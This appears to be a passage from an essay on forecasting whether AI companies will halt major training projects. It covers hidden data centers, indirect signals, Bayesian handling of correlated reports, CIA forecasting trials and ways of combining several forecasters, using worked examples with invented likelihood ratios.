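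Secret data centers are the hardest problem on his list, and automation will make it worse. A hidden project today needs both chips and skilled people, any of whom might talk. If AI systems could do the research, a hidden project would need only the chips, and fewer people would know about it.

### Why a building does not show what happens inside

An observer who finds the right data center can tell from its heat that the chips are running, but not whether they are training a new model, testing a research idea or answering customers' questions. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more than it could supply, so if it stopped all training, it could probably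 fill many of the free chips with paying work.

Chips are too expensive to leave off, so a running data center is almost no evidence about whether its owner has halted training. Suppose a site would be hot 90% of the time after a halt and 98% of the time if training continued. Heat then has a likelihood ratio of 90/98, or 0.92, and lowers a 5% forecast of a halt to 4.6%. Outsiders will rarely see a cold site, but one would have a likelihood ratio of 10/2, or 5, and raise the forecast to 21%, unless the owner had moved the work elsewhere.

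Inspectors with access to the chips could learn more by measuring power and memory use to distinguish training from inference, or by rerunning part of a declared job to check that it gives the same result. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, since much of it consists of running the model to produce answers that a grader then scores. Such measurements may not distinguish permitted research from banned research at all, and inspectors can check only the chips they know about.

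Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with enrichment plants, but they can measure how enriched the uranium is. An AI chip leaves no comparable material behind, so inspectors would depend on records kept while it was running.

### Reading indirect signs

Some observers look for small side effects of secret work. Reworr, a researcher at Palisade Research, tried to predict OpenAI's releases from the Twitter activity of about 30 red-teamers named in the company's safety reports. Red-teamers get access to a new model a few weeks before launch, so Reworr expected them to be busy and post less. Their activity dipped slightly before launches, but the signal was too weak to be reliable. Reworr attributed this to the small number of accounts and Twitter's limits on collecting data.

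More data might not be enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the testers average 300 posts in an ordinary two weeks and 270 in the two weeks before a launch. If holidays, conferences and news give both totals a standard deviation of about 60 posts, the total will be 270 or lower in 31% of ordinary periods and 50% of periods before a launch, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Longer records would measure the average dip more precisely, but one quiet fortnight would still be a weak signal.

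The method would be even less useful for detecting a halt, because testers with no new model to attack would post as usual, as they do in most weeks when a company is continuing its work.

Reworr suggests other indirect signs, including changes in hiring and in the code that employees publish. Job advertisements are easy to count but cost almost nothing to leave online, so a company that had stopped a project might keep advertising for it. New employees are better evidence because the company has to pay them. A fall in hiring is harder to interpret because a budget cut or better AI tools could also cause it.

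With so many possible signs, a few will seem to work by luck. If someone tests 20 useless indicators, each with a 5% chance of seeming to predict past releases, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Forecasters can reduce this risk by choosing an indicator and the direction they expect it to move before they look at the data, then testing it on releases they have not yet examined. They cannot yet test indicators of halts this way, because no leading AI developer is known to have halted.

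## How should weak and overlapping signals be combined?

An observer usually hears several things about a program at once, and some of them repeat each other. Suppose she gives an AI company a 10% chance of halting its largest project by the end of next year, and then four pieces of news arrive. (The ratios are invented.)

| News | Likelihood ratio for a halt, taken alone |
|---|---|
| A newspaper reports that the leaders are debating whether to stop | 3 |
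| A second newspaper reports the same debate | 3 |
| The leaders endorse a general slowdown of the industry | 1.2 |
| The company signs a new contract for computing power | 0.7 |

Under Bayes' rule she multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by each ratio in turn:

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84

Odds of 0.84 correspond to a probability of 0.84/1.84, or 46%. But both newspapers got the story from the same insider. Once he had decided to talk to reporters, the second story was about equally likely whether or not a halt was coming, so it adds a ratio of 1 and not 3:

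(1/9) × 3 × 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 22%

Counting one man twice more than doubles the forecast.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem independent but come from one source, and it can happen without anyone lying. For example, one newspaper reports a rumor, a second attributes the same story to "people familiar with the matter," a website cites both, and a rival's executive mentions the rumor at a conference. If the first reporter then hears it from someone who was there, he may think the story has been confirmed. Nearly 100 Pentagon reports likewise came from one man, code-named Curveball.

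The rule for two reports is

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

If the second reporter had also seen an internal memo about the debate, the second factor might be 1.5, and the forecast would be 30%.

An observer often can't tell whether two newspapers share a source. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that they do, and that an insider would talk of a debate in 60% of cases where a halt is coming and 20% of cases where it isn't. If the newspapers have separate insiders, both stories would appear in 36% of cases where a halt is coming (60% × 60%) and 4% of the others. If they share an insider, both stories would appear whenever that person talks, so the figures stay at 60% and 20%.

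combined ratio = (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 36%) / (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 4%) = 3.5

The result is much closer to 3 than to 9, because two matching stories are more likely to appear when they share a source. Even a good chance that the sources are separate raises the forecast by only two percentage points, to 24%.

People do not make this correction naturally. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was made more obvious. The participants were using a structured method that intelligence agencies recommend, so a formal procedure will not prevent double counting unless it includes a step for finding duplicates.

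### Sources that partly overlap

Two insiders may work in the same team, hear the same rumors and misread the same meeting. Their accounts are then neither independent nor identical. For n reports whose errors have a correlation of r, the effective number of independent reports is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation r runs from 0, when the errors are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. If each report alone has a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3 raised to the power of the effective number of reports.

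| Correlation of errors | Effective number of reports | Combined ratio | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4.3 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 3.4 | 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 22% |

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. It gives the smaller number of independent measurements whose average would be as precise as the average of n measurements with correlated errors. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reports are as informative as just under two independent ones.

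The formula is exact for likelihood ratios only if the reports are like continuous measurements, with normally distributed errors, equal strength and the same correlation between every pair. A newspaper story either appears or doesn't, so the formula is only approximate for news reports. It can mislead when the overlap is uneven. If two of three stories come from one insider and the third from someone unconnected, the observer should count two sources instead of estimating an average r.

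The correlation must also be between the reports' errors, not the reports themselves. Two excellent reporters will nearly always agree because both are right, so their agreement is no reason to discount either.

### When "no halt" includes a pause

Even two insiders who have never met can provide overlapping evidence. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of CIA research in which he took part, gives the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. After weeks of threats, the only believable alternative to an invasion is that the large country is applying pressure just short of war. It would move troops in either case, so the movement has a likelihood ratio near 1, even though it seems to point strongly to an invasion.

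A pause has the same effect on forecasts of a halt. The next table divides the 90% chance of no halt into a 20% chance of a pause and a 70% chance of neither. Leaders would debate stopping before a pause almost as often as before a halt. The ratio for one report is still 3, because the chance of a report when there is no halt averages 20% across those two cases.

| Outcome | Prior | Chance of a report of debate | After one report | After a second, from a separate insider |
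|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10% | 60% | 25% | 35% |
| Pause | 20% | 55% | 46% | 58% |
| Neither | 70% | 10% | 29% | 7% |

Multiplying the odds by 3 twice would have put the chance of a halt at 50%. The right answer is 35%, because the second report multiplies the odds by only 1.6. The first report had already made "neither" unlikely, and the second is hardly evidence for a halt over a pause. Every AI stop so far has been a pause or a slowdown, so a forecaster who lists only "halt" and "no halt" will often make this mistake.

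### How much do the guesses matter?

The observer invented her ratios, so she should check how the forecast changes when she varies them. Each row below changes one input to the 22% forecast, except the last, which changes all three ratios.

| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 12% | 20% | 39% |
| Insider's account | 1.5 | 12% | 5 | 32% |
| Endorsement | 1 | 19% | 1.5 | 26% |
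| Contract | 0.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 26% |
| All three ratios | As above | 8% | As above | 43% |

The range from 8% to 43% is too wide, because she is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about all three. If the three errors are unrelated, a fairer range is about 12% to 36%. Judging by the table, an afternoon spent finding out what the insider could have known would narrow the range more than any amount of thought about the endorsement.

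The contract may affect the decision as well as reflect it, because a company that has signed has more to lose by stopping. Zlotnick gives the example of President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy gave them to keep missiles out, but a mechanical analyst would have taken them as evidence of missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give them if missiles were on their way. For such events, Zlotnick advises imagining that the odds were even beforehand and judging what they would be afterward. If the observer thinks the contract would lower an even chance of a halt to 41%, its ratio is 41/59, or about 0.7.

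Her list may also leave out things that did not happen. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Schweitzer's description of CIA work in the 1970s, recommends adding an item for how likely it is that *only* the listed events would occur under each hypothesis. Suppose another sign, such as a hiring freeze, would have appeared by now in 40% of cases with a halt ahead and 10% of the others. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or 0.67, which lowers the forecast from 22% to 16%.

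### A program that can stop and restart

So far the question has been whether the company will halt by a certain date. Asking whether the project is stopped *now* is harder in one respect, because the answer can change while the observer is collecting evidence. Zlotnick called this nonstationarity. In the summer of 1962, for example, Soviet leaders said that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them could not assume it would stay that way, since governments can change their minds.

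A hidden Markov model allows for such changes. It treats the program as being in one of two states, running or stopped, where "stopped" covers both pauses and halts. The model is "hidden" because outsiders cannot see the state directly, and "Markov" because next month's state depends only on this month's. Suppose a running program has a 1% chance of stopping in any month, and a stopped one has a 9% chance of restarting. Each month the observer takes two steps.

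First she allows for a change since last month. If p was her probability that the project was stopped, it becomes

p × 0.91 + (1 − p) × 0.01

Then she multiplies the odds by the ratio for the new evidence, as before. In this version, the insider tells both newspapers that the work has already stopped, and the other news comes in the following months. The ratios now compare a stopped project with a running one, but for simplicity their values stay the same.

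| Month | News | Ratio | Probability before the news | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insider's account | 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | Endorsement | 1.2 | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| 3 | Contract | 0.7 | 25.2% | 19.1% |

The result is 19% instead of 22% because the insider's account was two months old by the end. At these rates, the probability moves a tenth of the remaining way back to 10% each month. After another year without informative news, it would be just under 13%.

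The second newspaper is a bigger problem here, because it may publish a month after the first and look like new confirmation, and the model can correct for old evidence but not for duplicates. If the observer counts it in the second month with a ratio of 3, her probability rises to 53%, and it is still 40% after the contract.

Schweitzer's team dealt with aging evidence more crudely. Their question always concerned the next 30 days, so they dropped items that were too old and recalculated from their starting estimates, which they updated from time to time. Each item therefore kept its full weight until they dropped it. The hidden Markov model avoids this sudden change, but it depends on the rates of stopping and restarting, which nobody knows well. It also gives a project that stopped a year ago the same chance of restarting as one that stopped last week, which is unlikely to be right.

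### The CIA's trials

The CIA began studying these methods in 1967 and tested them on unresolved questions. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial from September 1969, when some intelligence officers feared that the Soviet Union would attack China within the month. Six senior analysts from six offices gave starting probabilities of 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

Every week, each of the six analysts updated his estimate by intuition and listed the events that had influenced him, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reserves. The six lists were then combined and duplicates merged. For example, a Soviet diplomatic probe mentioned by one analyst and a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials mentioned by another became a single entry. Each analyst then estimated how likely every event was if an attack was coming and if it was not, and a second set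 of probabilities was calculated from these answers.

No attack came. The calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and so closer to the truth, but it was always higher for the analyst who had started at 85%. Fisk concluded that the method could not be said to excel at forecasting. The evidence for it is even weaker than his count suggests, because all six analysts were judging the same event and any rule that lowered their estimates would have looked good. For example, halving each intuitive estimate would have brought all six closer to the truth.

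Schweitzer's reports came later and covered three subjects:

- a possible North Vietnamese offensive in the dry season of 1974
- war between the Soviet Union and China, from the summer of 1974
- war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, from the autumn of 1974 to June 1976

Analysts submitted items of evidence, a coordinator combined them into one list, and each analyst rated the full list independently. An analyst who thought two items overlapped was supposed to rate only one. In one example, Israel's finance minister described the economy as one of war and scarcity. An analyst estimated a 99% chance of such a statement if Israel was planning to attack Syria and an 80% chance if it was not. The ratio of these two chances, 1.24, raised the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%.

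None of the feared wars broke out during the periods studied. Schweitzer found that the calculations moved toward "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' own judgment did, but he accepted that nobody could know the method's predictive value until one of the wars happened. Zlotnick had earlier pointed out that the status quo usually continues, so a test on current events needs many trials to include even a few surprises. Tests of halt forecasts have the same problem, since a method that always leans toward "no halt" will look accurate for years.

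The trials gave better evidence that the method helps people find out why they disagree. Before the 1969 trial, the analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether they had. Afterward the record showed, for instance, that one analyst considered Soviet premier Kosygin's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

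### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA. Intelligence agencies came to teach it, and did not generally adopt the Bayesian method. In Heuer's method, the analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, so the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

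In the invented case, an analyst might rate each newspaper story −1 for "no halt" and the contract −1 for "halt," and treat the endorsement as consistent with both. "No halt" then scores −2 and "halt" scores −1, so a halt ranks as more likely. Counting the two stories as one would produce a tie, although the probability of a halt is only 22%. The method does not use the 10% prior. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that it departs from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses start out far from equally likely, as "halt" and "no halt" nearly always do.

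The best-documented test is in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. Assuming the characteristics were independent, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities for the four tribes as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

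Analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Many analysts gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, with totals averaging 177% among those who used the method and 154% among the others. Those who used the method were much better at judging which characteristics were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

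Adjusting the answers arithmetically helped more. Making each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100% cut the group's average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 adjusted answers cut it to 9. But much of this gain came from pulling extreme answers toward the middle. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst.

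Other experiments have been no kinder to the method:

- Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 people cases with informants of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Those who used competing hypotheses were no more consistent than those who used no method.
- Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, told 159 mock expert witnesses that the defense, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. People hired by the defense stressed the evidence that helped it, and the method did not significantly reduce this. Their comparison group also considered alternative explanations, only less formally, so this was a test of the table and not of the habit.

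Otzipka and Volbert also cite earlier studies in which the method made people without professional experience less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

These results do not prove that a Bayesian procedure is better. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared the analysis of competing hypotheses with a method that broke Bayes' rule into steps. Neither method improved accuracy or handled correlated evidence well, but adjusting and averaging the answers again produced large gains.

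Brief teaching has worked better. In Mandel (2015), *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, 43 analysts solved similar problems before and immediately after a short lesson. Their probabilities became more consistent with Bayes' rule. Karvetski and Mandel report that the share who always chose the hypothesis they had just rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. The lesson used tree diagrams, which work well with whole numbers. Of 100 companies like the one in the example, 10 will halt, and 6 of those will produce a story about a debate. Of the 90 that won't halt, 18 will produce one. So 6 of the 24 companies with such a story, or 25%, will halt.

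### Several forecasters

Suppose three people study the same company and give a 5%, 20% and 50% chance of a halt. The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities, which gives 25%. Another is to average the log odds, the logarithms of the odds. This is the same as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root:

(1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.24, or 19%

The second method gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining expert opinions, illustrates the advantage with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives the bed he checked a tiny probability and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed only 50%, while averaging log odds gives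 it a much more sensible 95%.

The same feature does harm when a forecaster is extreme without good reason. If the first forecaster of the halt had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the log-odds average would drop from 19% to 6%, while the ordinary average would barely change. A forecast of exactly zero would make the log-odds average zero, whatever the others forecast. Schweitzer's team had the same problem with single items of evidence and replaced every zero with a very small number.

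Neither average is right if the forecasters know different things. The thesis gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will land heads. The combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it rises to 3/4 if they saw different flips, because there have then been two heads. Moving an average further from the starting probability, here 1/2, is called extremizing.

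Combining signals starts from the prior, and for rare events it matters that the prior is not 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one because it is further from 10%, although it is closer to 50%.

The invented company also starts at a 10% chance of a halt. Suppose two forecasters have each spoken to one insider, whose account has a likelihood ratio of 3, so each forecaster raises the chance to 25%.

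| What the forecasters know | Right combination |
|---|---|
| Same insider | 25% |
| Insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 32% |
| Separate insiders with unrelated errors | 50% |

Extremizing away from 50% would move the forecast in the wrong direction. Squaring odds of 1 to 3 gives 1 to 9, so two reasons to expect a halt would lower the forecast to 10%, where it stood before there was any evidence.

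Extremizing therefore helps when forecasters hold separate evidence and agree on the prior. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve a certain kind of average than to harm it if the forecasters have different amounts of information. But the paper measures extremeness from 50%, so its result is a poor guide to rare events. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information reduces the right amount of extremizing and can even make the opposite adjustment better. People who follow AI companies mostly read the same few reporters, so a forecaster combining these people's views should extremize little or not at all, unless she knows that some of them have their own sources.

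Forecasts from AI models need the same caution. Lichtendahl and colleagues combined forecasts from machine-learning programs for loan defaults and defective used cars, and their method was more accurate than existing ones. They warn that such programs often pick up similar features from their training data. If ten answers from one language model have errors with a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to only 1.1 independent answers. Models for loans and cars can also be fitted to thousands of past outcomes, whereas no leading AI developer is known to have halted a dangerous program.

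### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can make different kinds of error, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three kinds, using the example of someone asked for the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice, which is 25%.

- **Bias** is a consistent error in one direction. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%.
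- **Lack of information** limits even a perfect reasoner. Someone who learns the result of the first flip can say 0% or 50%, which is better than 25% but still uncertain.
- **Noise** is variation unrelated to the outcome. Someone who hears the result of a different coin's flip, and takes it for the first one, will also say 0% or 50%, but for no good reason.

Satopää and colleagues estimated how much bias, noise and missing information each contributed to forecasting error. They used data from a tournament that US intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which thousands of people forecast political and economic events, and looked at forecasts from 30 days before each question closed. Noise accounted for about half of the error in a typical comparison group, and bias and missing information for about a quarter each. Training in probability was meant to reduce bias, but it worked almost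 entirely by reducing noise. The best forecasters had less of all three. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst, their average error was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone.

These shares depend on the statistical model, which could classify an unrecognized pattern as noise. They may also differ for halts, because outsiders probably lack more information about a decision known to only a few executives than about, say, Serbia's application to join the European Union.

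The status quo changed in only about a fifth of the tournament's questions, and ordinary forecasters consistently overestimated the probability of change. A halt is a change from the status quo, so an observer with no forecasting record should suspect that her first estimate of its probability is too high.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied the same model to ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of scattered information. Averaging treats every disagreement as noise, so if one of five forecasters says 60% because she has seen a memo, averaging loses most of what she knows. The group should ask why she differs before averaging the forecasts.

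A lone observer can also reduce noise by writing down her ratios, putting them away for a week and estimating them again without looking at the first set. If she gave the insider's account a ratio of 3 the first time and 1.5 the second, her forecast has fallen from 22% to 12% without any new evidence.

### The case against numbers

These ratios are judgments rather than measurements, since nobody has watched a hundred AI companies decide whether to halt. That is the usual objection to using them, but a stated ratio can at least be seen and corrected. Someone who says that a report "makes a halt somewhat more likely" has also chosen a ratio without revealing it. Zlotnick records the same objection from critics in the 1960s, who said that analysts would never agree on the exact figures. He replied that analysts who use words disagree just as much, only less visibly, and that people have always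 put numbers on uncertain events when they bet.

That reply defends numbers as a way of showing one's reasoning, and the 1969 trial supports it. But it doesn't establish that numbers make forecasts more accurate, and the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. The gains in accuracy came from simple corrections, such as making probabilities add up and averaging several people's forecasts, so an observer with little time should start with those.

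A separate objection is that "22%" suggests false precision because it looks like a measurement. Schweitzer warned that readers constantly give such numbers more credit than they deserve, and his charts showed the range of the analysts' estimates as well as the middle. Rounding helps and barely reduces accuracy. If the true chance is 22%, reporting 20% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0008 on the scale from 0 to 2, while reporting 46%, the result of counting the insider twice, worsens it by about 0.11. The observer can safely say "about one in five, and probably between one in eight and one in three," as long as she keeps the calculation for anyone who wants to check it.

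Deliberate deception is the most serious of the three objections. A company under investigation might plant a story about a debate it isn't having. The forecast should account for this possibility, as with the intercepted Iranian calls. If 10% of companies that mean to continue would plant such a story, the chance of seeing one without a halt rises from 20% to 28%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 2.1, and the forecast from 22% to 17%. If half of them would plant one, the ratio is 1 and the story no longer affects the forecast. The endorsement and the contract alone put the forecast just under 9%, below where it started.

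She cannot learn from the calculation how common such deception is, so she has to guess, and her guess will depend on what she already believes. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst in 1962 who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba would also have doubted the refugees who said they had seen them. She can best protect herself by relying mainly on costly signals.

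Forecasters may also distort their own numbers. When their names appeared beside the calculated trend lines, some of Schweitzer's analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted. His team almost eliminated this by removing the names and giving the analysts a separate, signed chart for their hunches. A group forecasting halts could do the same, particularly if some members have argued in public that a company will or won't stop.
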